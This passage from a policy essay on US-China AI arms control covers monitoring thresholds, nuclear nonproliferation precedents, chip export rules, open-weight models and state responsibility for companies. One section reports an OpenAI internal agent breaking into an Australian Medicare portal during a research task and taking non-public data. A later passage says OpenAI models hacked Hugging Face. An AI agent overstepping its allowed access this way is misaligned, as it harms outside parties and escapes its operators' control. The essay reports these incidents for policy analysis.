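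Gan then asks how much monitoring would deter each side from cheating. In his illustration, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 from a mutual pause, 3.2 from cheating successfully and 1.0 from an open race, which is also what it gets if the other side catches it in time. Cheating is no better than pausing on average if the chance of detection in time is at least (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%. If monitors would detect cheating at an average rate of m times per month, their chance of detecting it within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw), so m has to be at least 0.383/w, and a shorter window requires more monitoring.

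The countries will also accept only a limited amount of monitoring. Pausing instead of racing raises each country's payoff by 1.5, and each unit of m lowers it by 27, so neither will accept m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The two conditions can both hold only while the window is at least 6.9 months long, and in the example it falls below that in month 18.9. After that, the monitoring needed to deter cheating lowers each country's payoff by more than the pause raises it.

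Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to month 31.8, while doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start. If both sides also commit to the same safety research and can verify it, the pause lasts until month 25.5. All of these fall far short of the five-year pause in Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project that Gan uses as his test case. The problem is worse if the follower has as much computing power as the leader, because it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

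The exact number of months means little, because Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and says that no evidence guides some of them. The finding that the time to respond gets shorter is more reliable, provided that computing power keeps growing during the pause. Companies would have every reason to keep building data centres for their customers, and those data centres would shorten the time to respond. An agreement could slow this by limiting the growth of data centres, but the commercial cost would be high.

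Two of the assumptions make agreement look easier than it would be. The cost of monitoring includes only resources, not the secrets that inspectors might learn. And although a 32% chance of detection makes cheating unprofitable on average, 68% of attempts would still go undetected. By Gan's formula, reducing the undetected share to 10% at the start of the pause would take about six times as much monitoring, which is more than either country in his example would pay for.

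### What could be ready before a treaty

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) examines three types of nuclear agreement and is fairly optimistic. He thinks that, with the right preparation, verifying AI development on thousands of specialised chips would pose no worse problems than those nuclear inspectors have managed. That preparation includes developing affordable ways to check hardware without exposing what it is doing. He also recommends building an incomplete system early, with enough legal authority to close its gaps quickly once governments want to. His optimism depends on dangerous models continuing to need thousands of chips. If that number falls at the rate Ho and colleagues estimate, they could stop needing that many within a few years.

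Panda and McKeon also want technical work to begin before an agreement is politically possible, and they propose an exchange between nuclear and AI verification experts. They say governments should settle definitions early and avoid planning only for the worst case. They think politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has, which suggests that better chips alone may not lead to an AI treaty.

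Joint tests have helped countries verify a threshold before. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they disagreed for years about how to measure an explosion. In 1988 each let the other's scientists bring instruments to one of its own tests, and the treaty took effect in 1990 with new verification rules. For AI, two countries could measure the same training run and compare their estimates of its size. They could choose an old or deliberately ordinary model so that the company gave away nothing valuable.

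Daley cites another precedent, an international group of scientists that spent two decades developing ways to monitor a complete ban on nuclear tests. Two decades is too long for AI, so he suggests short rounds of testing by laboratories, chip makers, cloud companies and government agencies, at first without any formal agreement. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. A company has little commercial reason to pay by itself for equipment that would let a foreign government check its data centres, so how many of these designs become prototypes may depend on public funding.

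## Can the spread of commercial AI be stopped as the spread of the bomb was slowed?

Even a perfectly verified agreement between the United States and China would lose much of its value if dozens of other countries, or a few criminal groups, could get the same models. Governments once worried about the bomb in a similar way. In March 1963 President Kennedy said that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today only nine do.

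As far as anyone knows, none of the nine nuclear-armed states has sold a finished bomb, which fits the theory's assumption that owners keep their weapons. But companies have sold reactors, fuel, pumps and special steel for decades, and nonproliferation policy has largely been an effort to control that trade.

### How nonproliferation dealt with companies

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons makes its members responsible for what their companies export. A member may supply nuclear material, or equipment designed to make it, to a country without the bomb only if the material comes under IAEA safeguards. In 1974 a committee of supplier countries published a list of the equipment covered, called a trigger list because selling an item on it triggers safeguards.

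In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device containing plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main nuclear exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. Its guidelines are not legally binding, and each government applies them through its own export licences. In 1992, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's weapons programme, the group extended its guidelines to a list of dual-use goods such as precision machine tools.

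The group's common rules also made it less damaging commercially for a government to refuse a sale. In the mid-1970s France agreed to sell Pakistan and South Korea plants for extracting plutonium, and West Germany agreed to sell Brazil equipment for almost every stage of the fuel cycle. A government that turned down such a deal alone would have lost the order to a foreign competitor.

An American company that wants to export a reactor or its fuel needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and Washington must first have signed a cooperation agreement with the buyer's government. Engineers need separate permission even to advise a foreign nuclear programme. Most cooperation agreements only require American consent before the buyer enriches American-supplied material, though the United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment in its 2009 agreement. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and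 the A-bomb*, overstate the commitments when they describe nearly 50 countries with such arrangements as agreeing not to enrich uranium.

The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan evaded these controls. From 1972 he worked in Amsterdam for a subcontractor of Urenco, a company that the British, Dutch and West German governments had set up to enrich uranium in centrifuges. He copied Urenco's centrifuge designs, learned who supplied the parts, and went home in December 1975. Pakistan then bought what it needed from European firms, often as separate components that were not on any control list.

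By the late 1980s Khan's network was selling as well as buying, and its customers included Iran, North Korea and Libya. A Malaysian engineering firm made thousands of centrifuge parts for the Libyan order and later said it had thought they were for the oil and gas industry. In October 2003 American and British intelligence tracked some of the parts to a German-owned ship, whose owner diverted it to Italy. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December.

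Libya had been buying equipment for years and had a bomb design, but it never enriched a useful amount of uranium. It lacked some essential parts and the engineers to make the machines work. Information was harder to contain than hardware. Swiss investigators found plans for a compact warhead on computers belonging to a family of engineers who had worked for Khan. Switzerland destroyed the files, but nobody could be sure these were the only copies.

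In April 2004, two months after Khan confessed on television, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540. It requires every UN member to stop nuclear, chemical or biological weapons from reaching non-state actors, meaning people and organisations acting without a state's lawful authority. Governments must guard and account for related materials and control their export, transit and financing. A committee collects governments' reports but cannot inspect a factory or fine a company.

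The Council could pass a similar resolution on AI without waiting for a treaty, though the United States and China can each veto one and both have companies that would lose sales. It would also be harder to write, because Resolution 1540 can treat any private owner of a nuclear weapon as a criminal, while private companies own nearly all frontier models, so an AI resolution would have to specify which companies may own which models.

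### What there is to control

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz describe the nuclear regime as "essentially an export cartel on nuclear materials". A cartel works only if its members control something nobody can get elsewhere. The table compares fissile material with the main things a country or group needs to build or use advanced AI.

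| | Can anyone count it? | Can a buyer copy it? | Can the seller take it back? | Who profits | Control in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Yes, by weight | No | Sometimes, as spent fuel | Fuel and reactor companies | Safeguards and export licences |
| AI chips | Roughly | Only with an advanced chip factory | Rarely | Chip designers, server makers, smugglers | US export licences |
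| Model weights | No | Yes, at almost no cost | No | Developers, and hosting firms if the weights are open | Company security; Chinese draft rules |
| Algorithms | No | Yes, once understood | No | Developers | Trade secret law; Chinese draft rules |
| Skilled people | Roughly | Slowly, by training others | No, though states can restrict travel | Employers and the people themselves | Contracts, visas, some travel limits |
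| Paid access | Yes, by account | The model no, its answers yes | Yes, for future use | Developers and cloud companies | Company terms; occasional US orders |

Of AI's inputs, chips are the most like uranium, and most American policy on AI's spread focuses on them. Algorithms and people are the hardest to control, because researchers publish papers and change jobs. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had told leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Since 2022 Americans have needed a licence to help Chinese factories make advanced chips, but that rule does not cover ordinary research on AI models.

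### American chip controls

The United States has required licences to send its best AI chips to China since October 2022, but has both tightened and relaxed the rules since then. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the United States got 25% of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The government would therefore profit from a trade it is supposed to restrict. On 15 January 2026 the Commerce Department began judging such sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains.

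Chinese companies could also use restricted chips without importing them, by renting time in data centres abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and tries to stop this. Exporters anywhere in the world now need a licence to ship advanced chips to any country if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million points on an official measure of processing performance, which equals roughly 760 Nvidia H100s at about 15,800 points each. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned.

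By the earlier figures for a large training run, 760 H100s could perform about 2.4 × 10^24 operations in 90 days. That is far below the 10^26 threshold in California's law, but close to what Ho and colleagues' estimate implies the same capability will need in two years.

The rule came after many chips had got through. The research firm SemiAnalysis says more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At 1.4 kilowatts each, that would be about a million H100s, enough for more than 30 runs of the size California's law covers. Newer chips use more power, so the true number may be smaller, though each would also do more computation. An inspector who lost track of fissile material on this scale would consider the system a failure. It is less clear that the chip controls failed, because without them chips would have been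 more plentiful and cheaper in China.

### Weights and paid access

The November rule also abolished an export category for model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce. The United States now licenses exports of the chips used to produce a model but has no export category specifically for weights. American companies still guard their weights because they would lose their main product if a competitor copied the weights.

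In June the Commerce Department briefly tried to control access instead, by requiring Anthropic to get licences before letting any foreigner use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Mayer Brown points out that this was new, since the department had said in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the usual methods of enforcement could not have worked, because a cloud service has no serial numbers to check and no warehouse to visit. A foreign customer can hide its location, and an American can legally obtain an answer and forward it abroad.

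Access to an AI model is easier to control than uranium in one way, because the seller can end it. But the customer keeps the answers it has already received and can use them to train another model, a technique known as distillation. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models.

China's proposed export controls have a different scope. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes a draft, published on 16 October, that covers 23 AI technologies involving models, agents and computing clusters. The controls would apply to deploying a restricted model overseas but exempt foreigners who use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already in the public domain would also be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. Companies have had to register certain transfers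 since the day the draft appeared.

These rules could eventually let Beijing stop a company from publishing a dangerous model. For now, they seem to let it supervise companies without obstructing them much. On 22 October, an account linked to Chinese state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

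### How far behind are open models?

Moonshot, a Chinese company, began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time since a commercially available closed model first reached Kimi's score on a broad index of ability. The gap was 64 days when the weights came out and 93 days on 3 December. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, published by Tom's Hardware, reports a similar estimate from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser.

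A fair estimate is therefore that the best open model is now three months behind the best closed one on sale. The real gap may be wider, because companies can keep stronger models private for months. It also varies by skill. But Raschka's figures imply that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Fable 5, which the US government had forced off sale in June. Anyone could download Kimi less than five months after Fable 5's launch.

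Moonshot tried to make the release safer by removing cyberattack material from training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, says Moonshot was unusually frank for a product launch about how it reduced the model's ability to write working exploits.

Klyman and Piliero warn that users can cheaply retrain an open model to remove its safeguards. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data is harder to undo. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues found that models trained without texts on dangerous biology resisted long attempts to teach them the subject afterwards, though they could still use such information if someone put it in a prompt. The method is less useful against hacking, because hacking draws on ordinary programming skill, and no developer will remove that skill from a model it wants to sell to programmers.

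Once the weights are public, chip controls do little to keep anyone from using them. Kimi K3, on which the new model is built, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits in the memory of about 18 H100s. That is roughly one fortieth of the November rule's limit, and renting 18 chips for an afternoon is an ordinary purchase. Libya, by contrast, had a bomb design but still needed a factory and years of skilled work to use it.

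Publishing a model's weights brings in less money directly than selling access, but other companies profit from it. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) reports that Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day by August, twice what OpenAI had handled through its own programming interface in late March. Such companies and their customers would have good reason to oppose limits on open releases.

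### Is nonproliferation the right model?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the spread of AI can be limited. *Superintelligence Strategy* combines sabotage as a deterrent with nonproliferation, which is meant chiefly to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors. They want governments to treat advanced chips much like fissile material, licensing sales and tracking where each chip goes, and they want companies to protect their model weights from spies and disloyal employees.

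*Chips for Peace* (2024), by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, adds an incentive to join. It proposes that the United States and its allies, which dominate the chip supply chain, regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with other members, and deny chips to countries that might undercut the arrangement. The proposal is named after Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civil nuclear technology, and resembles the nuclear bargain, in which countries gave up the bomb and got help with reactors. But a country that can download Kimi for free has less reason to accept conditions in return for American AI. Atoms for Peace is also an awkward precedent, because it supplied heavy water for the reactor that made the plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test.

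Kahn and Horowitz reject the whole framework. AI has uses throughout the economy, so restricting it does far more economic harm than restricting uranium. Smugglers and Chinese chip makers can weaken a monopoly on chips. Even a crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas a slightly worse AI model is only slightly less useful. Kahn and Horowitz would rather build on bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

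Their point about value applies better to rivalry between states than to misuse. An army with last year's model is at a disadvantage against one with this year's. But a criminal who wants to break into a hospital's computer systems needs only a model good enough to beat the hospital's defences, even if better models exist. Such abilities do have a threshold, although it rises as defences improve.

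Klyman and Piliero accept that governments can control who has enough chips to build the best models, but think that preventing a finished model from spreading is "next to impossible". They want states to agree on how they use AI, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 on how their navies should behave near each other. Such rules could restrain governments but would do little about the criminals and terrorists who worry Hendrycks and his co-authors.

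The RAND study by Boudreaux and colleagues traced the nuclear treaty to the superpowers' shared vulnerability and common interest, which suggests that politics matters as much as technology. The United States and China have shown some signs of a shared interest in AI. AsiaOne reports that they set up a dialogue and an incident channel for advanced AI in September, and that China's commerce ministry wants its controls partly to prevent the misuse of systems that write malicious software on their own. But by 1968 both superpowers already had large arsenals and lost little by trying to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. China is still trying to catch up in AI, and its companies win foreign users partly through open models.

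### What delay would buy

Nuclear policy did not completely stop the spread of the bomb either. It mainly delayed it, and governments used the time. Pakistan first tested a bomb 22 years after Khan came home with the designs. In the meantime, South Korea, Taiwan, Argentina and Brazil gave up work that might have led to weapons.

Controls on AI can delay its spread for much less time. On Ho and colleagues' sixfold estimate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power should trail by about 15 months. Moonshot trails by about three months, at least when compared with models on sale. It may have more chips than outsiders think, or it may have learned from the leaders' published work and their models' answers. Kaplan's disclosure about Anthropic's training runs also suggests that a good model no longer needs an exceptionally large run, which would help explain the small gap. A shortage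 of chips probably limits how many copies of a model China can run more than it limits how good the model is. The number of copies still matters a great deal in a war or a research race, where a country may want to run millions at once.

Kahn and Horowitz say that export controls give a country "a window of time", and that the question is what to do with it. For cyberattacks, a good answer is to let defenders use a new model before attackers can. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software and that defenders with access to it fix 200 a month. If an open model with the same ability appears after three months, 400 flaws remain, whereas a five-month delay would leave none.

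A badly designed control can waste the time it gains. If a control extended the delay from three months to five but kept half the defenders from using the model, defenders would fix only 500 flaws, and attackers would find more left than if the government had done nothing. Helen Toner made this objection to the June order. *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), a Financial Times article republished by The Irish Times, quotes her as calling export control "very poorly suited" to the aim, because it shut out foreign governments just when allies were supposed to be using the models for cyber defence.

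A delay of a few months is achievable, and it is worth having if defenders get early access. The delay ends as soon as one capable developer publishes its weights, however careful the others are. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for 12 days before publishing. Waiting 90 days would have lengthened the gap at release from 64 days to about 142, and it would have cost the company much less than a ban on open models. But Moonshot would have little reason to wait while DeepSeek, Alibaba or Amazon could publish first. The Nuclear Suppliers Group dealt with the same problem by getting the governments of competing exporters to refuse the same sales. For AI, that would require the US and Chinese governments to make their own companies wait at the same time.

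## Can companies be parties to an agreement, or only subject to it?

American and Chinese developers will all hold back a model for three months only if their governments order it or the companies promise it to one another. A treaty can only commit governments to order it, because treaties bind states and international organisations, and companies cannot join them.

The International Court of Justice applied this rule in 1952 to the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, which Iran had nationalised. The company had operated under a concession signed in 1933. Britain argued that the concession was also a treaty between the two governments, because the League of Nations had helped to bring it about. The court called it "nothing more than a concessionary contract between a government and a foreign corporation" and declined to hear the case.

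Companies can have rights under treaties they cannot join. Investment treaties, for example, let foreign firms take a government to arbitration. A company can also sign a contract with a foreign state. But if an American laboratory signed a contract with China to stay below some limit on computing power, the contract would not bind the US government, which could forbid the laboratory from honoring it.

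### When a company's act counts as the state's

In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission adopted articles on when a state is responsible for what people and companies do. Courts treat most of the articles as a fair statement of the law, though they are not a treaty. A state is responsible for its own organs, such as ministries and armies, even when they exceed their orders. It is also responsible for a company that the law has empowered to exercise governmental authority, such as a firm running a prison, and for private conduct that it instructed, directed or controlled, or later adopted as its own. Otherwise a state is not responsible for a company's acts, even if the company has its headquarters there.

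A state can be at fault even when the act is not its own. It has a duty of due diligence, which means taking reasonable steps to stop people on its territory from seriously harming other states. In the classic case, fumes from a private smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged farms in the American state of Washington, and a tribunal held Canada responsible in 1941. Governments disagree about how far the duty extends online. Australia has said that a state should take reasonable steps to end harmful activity on its territory if it knows about the activity and is able to end it. The United States has said it does not see enough state practice to call this a binding rule for cyberspace.

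The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is much stricter. The Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for governments, and the United States wanted to let companies in. Under the compromise in Article VI, companies may operate in space, but their state must authorise and continually supervise them, and it is responsible for their actions as if they were its own. In 2018 an American start-up, Swarm Technologies, launched four tiny satellites on an Indian rocket after American regulators had refused permission. The regulators fined the company $900,000, but the United States was still internationally responsible for the satellites.

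### An OpenAI agent in an Australian health portal

These rules would each treat a June 2026 incident differently. The most detailed account is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in Australia's parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked its public models' usual safeguards, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

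OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI told Australia on 10 September, in an email to an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email the next day and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. In the email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or credentials, and offered a briefing. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived and about three months after the breach occurred.

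Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the UN and complained directly to Sam Altman. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that three other government systems might have been affected. Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026) reported that Albanese ordered a forensic investigation. Australia also set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the breach strengthened its government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. As far as is publicly known, Australia made no legal claim against the United States, which accepted no responsibility.

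On the public facts, the breach was not an act of the United States. OpenAI is not an organ of the state, nobody has suggested that officials directed the agent, and the government has not adopted the agent's actions as its own. If a government laboratory had run the same agent, the United States would probably have been responsible even though nobody told the agent to break in, because a state is responsible for its organs even when they exceed their instructions. Private ownership therefore frees a government from responsibility it would have had if it had run the system itself.

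A due diligence claim would have been weak in June, since OpenAI itself seems not to have noticed the breach at the time. A claim over a second breach would be stronger. By September the US government knew that the company's agents could break into foreign government systems, and if it then required no precautions, it would find it harder to claim that it was unaware of the risk.

Under a rule like Article VI, Australia could have complained to Washington the day it learned of the breach, without having to show what any official knew. Compensation would probably have been small, because the direct effects were small. More importantly, the United States would have had to license and supervise OpenAI's agents beforehand. Such a rule would also help arms control, because a government could no longer excuse a broken promise by blaming a company.

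Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty would be hard to apply to AI. Rockets reach orbit a few hundred times a year, from known sites, while OpenAI alone had billions of agent runs to search. A satellite also has a launching state, but it is less clear which state would be responsible for a Chinese open model running on a server in Malaysia for a customer in Brazil. Article VI could sensibly cover the training of frontier models, which few companies do, and perhaps those companies' internal agents, but I don't see how it could cover everyone who uses a model afterwards.

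### What a company can do in an agreement it cannot join

Most companies affected by a treaty, such as chemical makers, are subject to it but not parties to it. The state makes the commitment and uses its own law to make firms comply. This is how the 1987 Montreal Protocol phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It applied to DuPont, which made roughly a quarter of the world's supply, through the US government. It also restricted trade with countries that did not join.

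The weakness of binding companies only through their governments is that a government may not know what its own firms are doing. In 2018 atmospheric scientists found that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years, although every country reported that production had ended. Scientists later traced about half of the increase to eastern China, where some factories were still using CFC-11 illegally. The Chinese government cracked down and emissions fell. Outsiders could detect the violation because the gas drifted out of the country, but a secret AI training run releases nothing comparable.

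Companies can also sign pledges that are not treaties. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which it would consider a risk intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

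The companies have done better at publishing frameworks than at binding themselves. METR's 2025 comparison of the frameworks covered twelve developers, but not Zhipu. In August 2025, sixty British members of parliament accused Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing full safety information. Google said it was meeting its commitments. Nothing further could happen, because a signatory risks only its reputation.

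The Seoul text makes no exception for a company whose competitors go ahead, but Anthropic and OpenAI have both since added one to their own policies. They can still say they comply, because each signatory sets its own thresholds and may change them. Few of the Chinese companies that matter most to Washington signed the Seoul text. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed separate commitments through a Chinese industry alliance in December 2024, so American and Chinese developers have promised each other little.

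States can hire companies as technical verifiers. From 1996 to 2003 the UN let Iraq sell oil to pay for food and medicine under sanctions, and it hired private firms, first Lloyd's Register and then the Swiss company Cotecna, to check the goods at the border. Their contracts required them to confirm that the goods had arrived and matched the paperwork, but not to check whether the prices were reasonable, so Iraq collected kickbacks by having suppliers overcharge. Cotecna had also employed the UN secretary-general's son, which damaged confidence in the programme even though an inquiry found no evidence that his father had influenced the contract.

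AI companies would have worse conflicts of interest, because the firms best able to check a frontier laboratory compete with it or sell it chips and computing power. They made a modest start in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested the safety of each other's models. But an arms control agreement would mostly concern unreleased models. The International Center for Law & Economics, citing an analysis in Lawfare, notes that the two companies tested only models already released to the public, and that fear of competition law may keep companies from testing unreleased ones this way.

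### When rivals agree to slow down

Finally, companies can make agreements with one another. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and dangerous capabilities. A joint slowdown would be a much larger commitment. In an essay quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

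On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published his call for the industry to pace itself, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis responded favourably the same day. Within a week, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that customers will get less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't object to a company slowing down by itself or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to companies asking the government for regulation.

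To win, the plaintiffs will have to prove that there was an agreement. Four executives saying in public that a slowdown would be good may show only that they would like one. If the executives did agree, arguing that they did so for safety might not be much of a defence. American courts condemn some deals between competitors, such as price-fixing, outright and judge others by their overall effect on competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineers' society's rule that stopped members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering was dangerous, but the court refused to weigh that argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

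European law has a closer precedent. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. The carmakers limited a technology that would have protected the public, while AI companies would say they are limiting one that endangers it. Regulators still have reason to be suspicious, since any group of market leaders that wants to compete less can make the same claim.

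*AI & Antitrust* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) reports that most of the competition experts consulted opposed a special antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown but wanted official guidance. One proposed that companies describe their plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which says whether the department intends to challenge it. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) points out that in the last weeks of the Biden administration, regulators withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors without replacing them. Regulators have since begun consulting on new ones.

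The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in Congress on 23 July, would create a narrow antitrust exemption. It would give developers a defence in court if they had worked together in good faith solely on a defined AI security risk (Office of Senator Schiff, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, 2026). The sponsors' main example is Chinese companies distilling American models. According to a summary of the same title by PolicyRisk, a legislative tracker, the bill would also cover "limited delays or restrictions" if companies notified the Justice Department, and courts could stop conduct that harmed competition. Schnabel and Crane support the bill in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026). It might protect companies that all held back a model until they had fixed a particular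 flaw, but it seems unlikely to protect a general agreement to slow progress.

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for the broader protection, and that the Trump administration dismissed the request as an attempt to protect their business from competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a "ruse". The president may not need a new law, because the Defense Production Act already lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for national defence and gives participants a legal defence against competition claims. Officials used it in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. But an administration that sees a slowdown as a way to shut out competitors is unlikely to sponsor such an agreement.

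Even a lawful agreement would be fragile. A company could hardly ask a court to enforce a rival's pause if the agreement might be illegal, so each would rely on the threat to resume development if another cheated. An agreement among American companies would also leave out Moonshot, whose best open model trails the closed ones by about three months. A pause longer than that could let Moonshot take the lead.

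Competition law thus gives companies a reason to seek regulation rather than agree among themselves. American law generally protects rivals who jointly ask the government for a rule, even one that would restrict competition, and they may all obey it once it exists. The legally safest way for OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down together is therefore to persuade the federal government to require it.

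### Who should be at the table?

Ian Bremmer, founder of the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, co-founder of DeepMind, want companies to take part directly. In *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), they argued that technology companies already exercise a kind of sovereignty over the digital world, and that governments cannot control AI without the firms that understand and run it. They accepted that these companies lack the legitimacy of elected governments, but thought an agreement without them would fail. Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI business, was running another AI company at the time, so he was also arguing for his own company to be included.

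In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and Allison (2023) start with the US and Chinese governments. They accept that private firms are far ahead of governments, but conclude that companies competing so hard are certain to give national interests too little weight. They propose a private conversation between the two presidents, advised by scientists from both countries, and eventually an agency like the IAEA. Each president would explain how his country was making sure that its companies did not export risks, which is close to the duty of due diligence. Companies would study the consequences of their own work and follow rules that a national commission had recommended.

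In October 2026, in the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, Ankit Panda and Christopher David LaRoche argued that governing AI domestically is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. The events of 2026 mostly support them. The Australian breach went unreported for weeks because of a gap in domestic supervision, and the courts have not settled how far the Pentagon can push one supplier. A government that cannot monitor or direct its own companies has little to offer a rival in negotiations. But domestic rules can take years, and no country wants to restrain its companies alone, so I would start international talks before the domestic rules are finished.

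Bremmer and Suleyman are right that negotiators need companies' knowledge, as they did when chemical firms helped to draft a treaty. Companies can supply that knowledge without becoming parties. In the International Labour Organization, founded in 1919, each country sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate. All four vote on new labour treaties, but only states can ratify them, so governments remain answerable for the result.

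Choosing which companies attend would be contentious. Amodei and Altman both addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, notes that a few rich companies could most easily afford the testing and verification both men favour. Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face hosts open models, told the same meeting that OpenAI's models had hacked his firm that summer. He said the safeguards on closed American models had stopped his staff from using them for defence, so they used an open Chinese model. A delegation chosen by the leading laboratories might not have included his account.

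### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

President Trump and President Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety, according to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first talks in New York in September. Bessent said the United States had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. A few days later, the governments announced a channel for reporting incidents and a regular dialogue, with another session due in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House now calls AI "Super Intelligence".

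Trump has been cooler in public. On the morning of his September summit with Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", adding, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

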